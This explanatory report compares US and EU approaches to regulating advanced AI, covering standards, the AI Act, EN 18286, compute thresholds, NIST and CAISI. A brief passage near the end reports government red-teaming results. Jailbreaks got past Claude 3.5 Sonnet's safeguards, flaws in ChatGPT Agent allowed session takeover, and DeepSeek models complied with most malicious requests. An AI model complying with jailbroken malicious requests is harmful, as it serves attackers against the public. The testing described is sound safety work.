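# Standards or Statute: How the United States and the European Union Regulate Advanced AI, and How Compute Thresholds Trigger Reporting

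## What are the two approaches, and where do compute thresholds fit?

Governments have two basic tools for regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI): technical standards, which are published specifications that companies choose to follow, and statutes, which are laws that companies must obey. The European Union has a general AI statute, the AI Act, and relies on standards for much of the technical detail. The United States has no general federal AI statute. It has voluntary federal guidance, some state laws and some older federal powers that apply to AI in some cases. In both the EU and the United States, many of the rules for the most capable models apply only once a developer has used more than a fixed amount of computation, called a compute threshold, to train a model.

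Standards and statute are closer to two ends of a scale than to separate options. A legislature can give a voluntary document a little legal force or a lot, often without changing its wording, and most systems combine several degrees of force. Toy safety law is a simpler example of this than AI regulation.

### What a standard is and who writes one

A standard sets out an agreed way of doing something. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* reproduces the formal definition, which is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus here means that no important interested party maintains its opposition on a point of substance, but it doesn't require unanimity. NIST's *Documentary Standards* uses Wi-Fi as an example. The engineering body IEEE publishes the 802.11 standards, which specify, among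 other things, the frequencies that wireless networks should use to avoid interfering with other devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standards body "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards bodies cannot make laws or impose fines. A company that ignores a standard may lose customers or break a contract that requires it, but it has not broken the law unless a law requires compliance with the standard.

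The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. ISO is a non-governmental network of national standards bodies, one per country. Experts from industry, government, universities and consumer groups draft its standards in technical committees. A joint committee of ISO and IEC handles information technology. In a guide from around 2013, ISO said a standard took about three years on average, a pace that is more of a problem for AI than for products like toys.

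Europe has its own regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (the second covers electrical technology). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask them to write a standard to support a particular law. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 does this for AI. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that drafters carefully distinguish between "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. A voluntary standard can therefore contain many requirements, which apply to anyone who wants to claim conformity with it.

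In the United States, private non-profit organisations write most standards, and another private body, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates the system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes itself in *General Information* as "a non-regulatory federal agency" within the Department of Commerce. It does measurement research, sends its experts to standards committees and publishes guidance. NIST may investigate a building collapse and make recommendations, but it leaves other groups, such as the International Code Council, to turn those recommendations into building codes. It also issues a few standards of its own, notably for government computer systems.

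NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, fits this pattern. Congress directed NIST to produce it, but it binds no company. NIST released it as guidance "for voluntary use" by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The framework is not a standard in the ISO sense, and NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides, distinguishes the agency's voluntary guidelines from standards produced by a consensus process. People debating AI law commonly call both "standards". This looser usage does little harm when the question is legal force, since both are voluntary texts that a law can later adopt.

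### Where binding rules come from

A US statute is a law passed by Congress or a state legislature. It stays in force until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. Statutes rarely contain every detail, so legislatures often authorise an agency to write regulations under them. Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008*, for example, allows the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to issue regulations as necessary to implement the act. Such regulations bind companies much as the statute does. But the agency has only the power that the statute gave it, and it normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before issuing a regulation.

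An executive order, a directive from the president mostly to federal agencies, is weaker than a statute. Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. The next president can also revoke it. Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes how George W. Bush revoked one of Bill Clinton's orders in February 2001 and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. On returning to office, President Trump likewise revoked the October 2023 executive order that contained the first compute threshold in US policy.

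In the EU, unlike in the United States, a "regulation" is a law in its own right. The European Parliament and the Council of member states usually adopt it together, and it applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation, so for the purpose of comparison it is a statute. A directive instead requires each country to pass its own law to achieve the same effect. The European Commission's *Toy safety* records that countries had until January 2011 to write the current toy directive into national law, while the regulation that replaces it will apply from 1 August 2030. Where an EU law allows it, the Commission can fill in or adjust details through secondary acts, a role similar to rulemaking by a US agency.

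### From voluntary to compulsory: the case of toys

Toy law contains every degree of legal force that matters for AI. The table puts them in order, weakest first.

| Instrument | Toy example | What happens if a maker ignores it | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary standard | ASTM F963 in the US before February 2009 | No legal penalty; perhaps lost business | The standards body |
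| Standard that earns a legal benefit | EN 71 in the EU | The maker must prove safety by another route | The standards body, but the Commission decides whether the new version earns the benefit |
| Standard that a statute makes compulsory | ASTM F963 in the US since February 2009 | The maker breaks the law | The standards body, unless the agency objects |
| Requirement in the statute itself | The US limit on lead in children's products | The maker breaks the law | Congress, or the agency within bounds that Congress set |

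ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes a toy safety standard called F963. According to ASTM International's *Safer Children's Toys*, the committee that develops it includes technical experts from universities, consumer groups, industry and government. Some of the standard repeated existing federal law, and the rest was advisory until Congress made it mandatory.

The European counterpart, a series called EN 71, has never been compulsory, but meeting it has legal effect. The EU toy directive lists essential safety requirements, covering risks such as chemicals, fire and electricity, and leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC. When the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a toy that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Commission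 Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2519* (2025) did this in December 2025 for new versions of two parts of EN 71, including one on the migration of certain elements out of toy materials. References to the older versions stay in place until June 2027, which gives makers time to adapt.

A toymaker who does not want to follow EN 71 can instead have the toy examined by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state. The law is mandatory, but the standard is only one convenient way of showing compliance, so ISO's guide goes too far when it describes standards as mandatory once an EU directive refers to them. According to Bisconti and Galisai, the legal effect comes from the standard's citation in the Official Journal, not from the standard itself.

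Congress went further in section 106 of the 2008 act, which made most of the 2007 edition of F963 a federal safety standard, beginning 180 days after enactment. ASTM must notify the CPSC of any later revision, which becomes binding 180 days after that notice unless the agency decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. CPSC's *Toy Safety* lists six successive editions that have been mandatory under this arrangement, the latest for toys made after 20 April 2024. In effect, a private committee drafts federal toy law and a federal agency can veto it. This gives the committee a lot of influence, but it keeps the law current without a new act of Congress each time.

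For lead, Congress set the limit itself rather than wait for a committee. Section 101 of the same act set it at 600 parts per million at first, 300 after one year and 100 after three, unless the CPSC found the last figure technologically infeasible for a product. The CPSC now applies the limit of 100 to accessible parts. Under the act, the CPSC must also review the limit at least every five years, lower it where technology allows, and grant exceptions under specified conditions.

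A single toy can fall under several of these instruments. A plastic train made for the American market must meet the statutory lead limit and the F963 limits on other heavy metals, such as cadmium and mercury, and its safety certificate must cite both. If the train has small magnets that can come loose, F963 caps their strength. Congress set the lead limit itself and left magnets, cords, noise and toy chests to the standard. Under the act, an agency regulation on lead prevails over F963 if the two conflict.

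How a law refers to a standard also affects how easily the law stays current. ISO distinguishes references to one dated edition, to the latest edition, and to an official list that the authorities keep up to date. A dated reference gives certainty, but it ties the law to an old text unless the legislature adds a procedure for updates, as it did with F963. A reference to the latest edition lets the standards body change what the law requires. The EU uses the Official Journal as a version of such a list, which lets the Commission check each new edition of a standard before it has legal effect.

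Like EU toy law, the AI Act puts duties in the statute and methods in standards. The main argument for this division, made by Bisconti and Galisai, is that a duty to manage risk that exists only in a statute remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks and checks that an auditor can follow. They also acknowledge that AI is harder to standardise. Standardisation assumes stable methods that let independent parties obtain consistent results, but an AI model can give different outputs to the same input. The methods for evaluating models are also immature, so a legislature can decide to rely on an AI standard well before anyone knows how to write a good one.

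### What a compute threshold decides

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), while FLOP per second measures how fast hardware can perform them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

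Total compute, measured in FLOP, is easy to confuse with computing speed, measured in FLOP per second, because the abbreviations look alike and some rules use both, the total for models and the speed for computing clusters. A cluster that sustained 10^20 FLOP per second would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 FLOP in a little under twelve days.

AI law has two main thresholds for total compute. The EU's is 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) has capabilities that bring systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The usual American threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. It first appeared in the 2023 executive order, and state laws and bills in Congress have since used it.

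The compute thresholds determine which developers have duties, and other provisions define those duties. Neither threshold is a cap, so a developer may train a model with 10^27 FLOP in either place if it meets the duties that apply. Toy law makes the same distinction. F963 covers toys for children under 14, but the CPSC requires outside testing and a certificate only for products intended mainly for children of 12 or younger. Like a compute threshold, these ages determine where a rule applies, while a separate limit of 100 parts per million sets how much lead is allowed.

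The two numbers alone therefore can't show which jurisdiction is stricter. The lower European number covers more models, other things being equal. How much each developer must then do depends on the duties the threshold triggers, which could range from a short notice to a regulator to a full programme of testing, security and incident reporting. Legislators can change the threshold and the duties independently. They can also put them in different instruments, with the threshold in a statute and much of the detail about how to comply in a standard or another voluntary document.

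Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which is their real concern. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" that picks out potentially dangerous models while sparing small companies and academic researchers. The article acknowledges that the filter is imperfect. A small model trained on biological or chemical data may be dangerous at a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. The article therefore recommends that every threshold come with a way to update it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a secondary act. Where a US statute fixes the number and gives no agency the power to revise it, only the legislature can change it.

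## How do voluntary standards gain legal force in the European Union?

AI standards gain legal effect in the EU the same way toy standards do, when they are cited in the Official Journal. Under the AI Act, this route mainly applies to high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does, not on compute. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product those laws cover. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties and can rely on a code of practice, which does not give them the same legal benefit.

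### Requirements without numbers

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers (the organisations that use the system), human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for keeping its products within the law.

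Like the safety requirements in the toy directive, Articles 9 to 15 are essential requirements, which leave the technical solution open. Article 15, for example, obliges a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It does not specify what accuracy means for a ranking of people, how large the test set should be, or how much worse the software may do on older applicants than on younger ones. The company has to answer these questions itself and defend its answers to an authority, which a standard is supposed to make easier.

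### The route from request to citation

The process starts with a standardisation request. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it issued the first AI request (M/593) in 2023, before the act's adoption, and an amended one (M/613) in 2025. The drafters therefore began writing standards while the law's text was still under negotiation. The request also requires the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

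CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials were observing the committee's work, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the act's implementation. The observers do not vote or draft, but they explain the law to the drafters and point out problems that would later prevent a standard from being cited. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft.

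When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies gather comments in their own countries and vote. The committee then considers the comments and revises the draft, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote. If they approve the draft, its prefix changes from prEN to EN. It is then a European standard, but has no special legal effect.

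The Commission then assesses whether the standard meets the terms of the request and gives the level of protection that the essential requirements demand. For AI, it uses its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service) rather than outside consultants. It can refuse a standard, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content as long as the text fits the law. If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision that publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can object afterwards, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

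Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act under Article 40. The European Commission's 2025 request restates that this presumption extends only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". For those requirements, an authority that doubts a system has to show where it falls short. As with the toy safety standard EN 71, a provider can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

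The presumption can also determine who checks the system. A provider of biometric identification software may assess its own product if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it needs a notified body (an outside assessor). The hiring-software company may assess itself either way, so it gains less from applying a standard.

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications by a secondary act if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. It may do this only while no suitable standard has been cited and none seems likely to be cited within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption as a harmonised standard, but they are slightly more compulsory because a provider that departs from them must justify its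 own solution as at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard on the same requirements is later cited, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specification.

### EN 18286, the first standard to finish

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete this route. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. BSI, the British standards body, announced its publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The Digital Policy Alert database also records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Spanish trade site Ingenieros.es reported in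 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October.

CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), shows what such a standard involves, although the published text may differ in places. It defines "quality" as compliance with the regulation, whereas in ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality includes what customers expect. A provider must list the legal requirements for each of its AI systems, choose how to meet each one, and assign responsibility for the work to named roles, up to top management. It must test the system against a written plan before sale, check its suppliers of data and components, control later changes, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. It must also keep documentation that an auditor can follow.

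The hiring-software company would still not find a figure for acceptable accuracy in the draft. Test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result, but the draft leaves the company to choose them. An auditor can then check that the company set a limit, tested against it and acted on the result. It is harder to judge whether the limit was sensible, and EN 18286 does not settle that.

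The draft also lets providers choose how to meet each essential requirement. They may use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or their own solution. As an example of the last option, the draft describes a maker of fall detectors that develops its own method from a risk assessment. A provider that uses its own solution must justify it and hold objective evidence that it meets the requirement.

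Annex ZA connects the standard to the law through a table that matches provisions of the act to clauses of the standard. Once the standard is cited, the presumption of conformity extends only to the matches in that table. These are some of the entries in the enquiry draft.

| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Clauses | Limits on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(a) | Strategy for complying with the law | 4.4, 9.3.1 to 9.3.3 | None stated |
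| Article 17(1)(d) | Testing and validation | 8.4 | None stated |
| Article 17(1)(f) | Data management | 8.5 | None stated |
| Article 17(1)(g) | Risk management | 8.1 | The provider's risk management system must comply with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 | None stated |
| Article 17(2) | Proportionality to the provider's size | None | Not covered |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | None stated |

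EN 18286 requires a risk management system but leaves its contents to a separate standard, prEN 18228, or to the provider's own method. A company that fully follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for the accuracy of its software or the adequacy of its training data. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* oversells the standard by saying that it "changes everything".

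The Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 mostly supports Article 17, in the next part of the same chapter. This leaves some doubt about whether the presumption covers Article 17. A 2026 amendment to the act refers to a presumption of conformity for both parts, so the legislators seem to assume it does.

### The missing standards and the new dates

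EN 18286 belongs to a set. Its enquiry draft lists five other main drafts.

| Draft | Subject | Articles it supports |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

Supporting documents cover bias, event logging and the evaluation of language and computer-vision systems, and not all of them will be cited separately. In October 2025, prEN 18228 was still a working draft, a stage before public enquiry. The target for the set was the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026, the Commission cited EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to be cited, so none of the five drafts in the table had legal effect at that time.

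The Commission's first request for standards, made in May 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025. That allowed less than two years, while ISO takes about three on average to develop a standard. Six months after the deadline, EN 18286 was only entering its enquiry stage.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded with measures they called exceptional and temporary. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts before passing them to the larger working groups for information and final comments. The boards also decided that a draft with a positive enquiry could skip the formal vote, with comments from the enquiry left for the next edition.

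The drawback of the second measure is that a draft can pass and go forward to citation even if a trade union or small company spots a flaw during the enquiry, the stage when people outside the committee can respond to a complete text. The standards bodies promised to begin the next edition immediately after publication, but until it arrives, the presumption of conformity would be based on the earlier one.

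A month later, the European Commission proposed changing the law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates in case these never came. The European Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

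| Duty | Earlier date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, subject to conditions | No such ban | 2 December 2026 |

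The delay will still have an effect after the duties begin. A provider that has put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, hiring software launched in November 2027 could stay on sale after December without complying with Articles 9 to 15. The exemption's usefulness will depend on which software updates count as significant changes. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

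The amendment is also meant to reduce the number of standards a company has to work with. The Commission must now request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the older product laws. AI in machinery has moved out of the act's main regime, and the Commission will add the corresponding requirements to the machinery law. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

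### Why a late voluntary standard delayed a binding law

The legislators were not legally required to wait for standards. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 notes that essential requirements support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". A company could have read Article 15, chosen a method and documented it. The European Parliament and Council gave a practical reason for waiting. They expected implementation costs to outweigh the benefits of keeping the original date, because there were no standards, common specifications or other guidance, and national authorities were also late.

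Working without a standard is expensive partly because every provider has to invent its own method and then persuade an authority that it is good enough, and authorities in 27 countries may disagree. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to prepare for that, but a small one might do better to wait or stay out of the market.

A missing standard can also prevent a product's manufacturer from using a cheaper procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside organisation, called a notified body, if it has followed harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps this option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover every AI requirement in Articles 8 to 15, and it has applied them. Suppose a toy contains an AI safety component that counts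 as high-risk. Because the AI standards are unfinished, its manufacturer could fully follow EN 71, the toy safety standard, and still need a notified body. Many such manufacturers would then need assessors at the same time, when the system for approving assessors was also behind schedule.

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications when the standards bodies miss their deadline, as they had. But the amending regulation lists common specifications among the things that were also late. To write them, the Commission would have had to solve much the same technical problems as JTC 21, with fewer experts. Because this fallback takes years to prepare, it puts little pressure on JTC 21 to work faster.

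So JTC 21, which has no power to make law, had considerable influence over when the law would take effect. It is hard to say how much, because national authorities were also late, which gave legislators a separate reason for delay. In this respect, the fixed dates look like an improvement on the Commission's proposal, under which slow drafting would have automatically postponed the duties, up to the final dates. Now the duties begin whether or not the standards are ready, unless the legislature changes the dates again. Because it has already changed them once, companies may expect a second delay and prepare less than they should.

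### Private drafting and public law

The dispute over whether private committees should have this role goes back to a case brought by James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder. The company had laid crushed stone under a building in Dublin, and it sued the supplier after the stone swelled and damaged the floors. The supply contract referred to a standard based on a European harmonised one, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the latter could interpret that standard. In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including the "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

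Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, argued that if standards are part of EU law, the public should be able to see who writes them. In a complaint to the Ombudsman, it described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, have consultants disclose their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working documents.

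The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the standards bodies' code of conduct, whose principles include transparency. Committee members receive the minutes and the list of participants, but the Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons against publishing the minutes, as the European Ombudsman noted in her questions. When CEO formally requested the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

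The standards bodies respond to the charge of industry dominance by saying that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation of any European AI standards work and has a task group on inclusiveness. Consumer, trade union and small-business organisations attended the Copenhagen plenary. The consumer body ANEC and its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Civil society therefore takes part, but it is unclear how much influence it has. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay several people to attend them. Without a public list of affiliations, outsiders cannot tell whether a few companies dominate. That is a good reason to publish one, even for those who suspect the complaint is exaggerated.

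The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and sent detailed questions in September 2025. She agreed at least partly with the complainant, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, so her request has only political weight.

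Another objection is that the committees are answering moral and legal questions, which engineers have no special authority to settle. Product standards traditionally deal with hazards such as heat or sharp edges, but the AI standards apply the same method to fundamental rights. In the EN 18286 draft, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm includes interference with a person's rights. The draft largely leaves it to the provider to decide questions such as how much discrimination by hiring software is acceptable. Under the draft, a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights, which is a recommendation in standards language. The annex on how to consult them, for example by identifying the groups at risk and informing them about the system, is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements.

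Defenders of the system can answer that the company would face the same question under the statute alone, with less structure and fewer records for anyone to check. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard, and Article 41 expressly allows it to step in when a standard neglects fundamental rights. National bodies that protect those rights can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authorities. This defence seems right for procedures like those in EN 18286, but it is less convincing for the forthcoming standards on risk management, data and accuracy. Once the Commission cites one of those, an authority that considers its treatment of discrimination too weak has to overcome a presumption in the company's favour.

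People can usually read a law for free, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for sale as a PDF. Standards bodies fund their work partly through such sales. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this arrangement by asking the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, largely on copyright grounds. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law.

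The judgment concerned a request for access to documents, so it did not oblige CEN and CENELEC to put their catalogue online for free. But by the judgment's reasoning, a small company should be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286 now that the standard has a citation. The European Ombudsman noted that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards. The Court did not decide whether the public may see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants from the meetings that produced them.

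## How does the United States use standards without a general AI statute?

US federal law favors private standards and has required agencies to use them since 1996. But there is no general federal AI statute for such standards to support. Voluntary AI documents, mostly from NIST, therefore gain some legal force case by case, through state legislation, government procurement, private contracts or court decisions.

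### The preference for private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private consensus bodies when they need standards to carry out their policies. An agency can use its own standard if the private one would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must explain the choice to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

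OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets the rules for how federal agencies use standards. It defines a consensus body as one with open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. It also encourages agencies to send staff to the committees that write standards. Agencies still decide whether to regulate and how much protection to require, and they can reject a standard that provides too little protection.

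Suppose a transport regulator wants railways to have a documented management system for AI in train signalling. It would first look at ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on AI management systems, and write its own only if that standard didn't fit. But it would also need a statute giving it power over train signalling, because neither the 1995 act nor the circular gives an agency authority to regulate anything.

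US agencies mostly choose from standards that private committees have already written for their own purposes, whereas the European Commission requests standards to fit a particular law. The US approach saves years when a suitable standard exists, but it helps much less with advanced AI models, for which testing methods are still immature.

Americans have also argued over whether people should have to pay to read standards that form part of the law. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, one of the two organisations in the European copyright case, for posting their standards online. In 2023, a federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use.

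### What NIST may and may not do

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a voluntary AI framework. NIST can test models, publish methods, bring experts together and sign research agreements with companies, but it cannot license a model, order a developer to hand one over or fine anyone.

In other fields, Congress has given NIST's work more force. The Secretary of Commerce can require federal agencies to follow NIST's security standards for government computer systems. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 lets NIST investigators enter the site of a building failure that killed many people and subpoena documents and witnesses. NIST has no similar power to investigate an AI developer after an accident.

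A reasonable argument for leaving NIST without such powers over AI is that companies may be more willing to share unflattering test results with an agency that can't punish them. But a company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, so an administration can redirect much of its AI work without a vote in Congress, as the current one has done.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

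NIST released its framework on 26 January 2023 after several public drafts and workshops, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The table applies each function to the hiring software from the European example.

| Function | What the organisation does | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Names an executive who can stop a release |
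| Map | Describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could harm | Records that employers will rank applicants with it and that older people could lose out |
| Measure | Tests for the risks and tracks them | Compares results for older and younger applicants |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat and acts on them | Retrains the model, restricts its use or withdraws it |

One subcategory, Measure 2.11, calls for an organisation to evaluate the fairness and bias problems it identified under Map and to document the results. The hiring-software company could take a few thousand past applications, have recruiters mark which applicants were qualified, and run all the applications through the software. If the software shortlisted 60% of the qualified younger applicants and 45% of the qualified older ones, the company would record the 15-percentage-point gap, how it measured the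 gap, and any weaknesses in the data. Under Manage, it would then decide what to do.

NIST deliberately left the acceptable level of risk to the user, so its framework does not specify whether 15 points is too much. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, leaves much the same gap. But an auditor can check EN 18286's requirements one by one, while NIST's framework lists outcomes from which an organisation may choose. That choice makes the framework easy to adopt, but makes a company's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" hard to test.

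NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. It published one on generative AI in July 2024, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure.

As of August 2026, NIST was still revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). The 2023 text treats the management of harmful bias as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it is unclear how much of its material on fairness will remain. The revision will not change the federal prohibition on age discrimination in hiring.

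### CAISI and testing by agreement

The framework mainly covers how organisations manage AI. A small unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), handles NIST's work on the most capable models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and towards foreign models.

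By October 2026 the unit had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence*, now uses it too. This report uses the older name, CAISI, because the unit is the same.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and joint research. This access depends on a developer signing an agreement,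 not on a compute threshold.

The arrangement has produced useful results. In November 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, the testers got past the model's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

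CAISI can test a model without the developer's agreement if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI's lack of legal power therefore matters most for closed models before release, when a test could still affect whether they are released.

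In June 2026, the administration reportedly directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The halt does not seem to cover testing methods. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments until 22 February on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model. In July, NIST also launched a separate platform that grades models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Outsiders can still learn how the government thinks people should test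 models, but they learn less about what its own tests of leading models have found.

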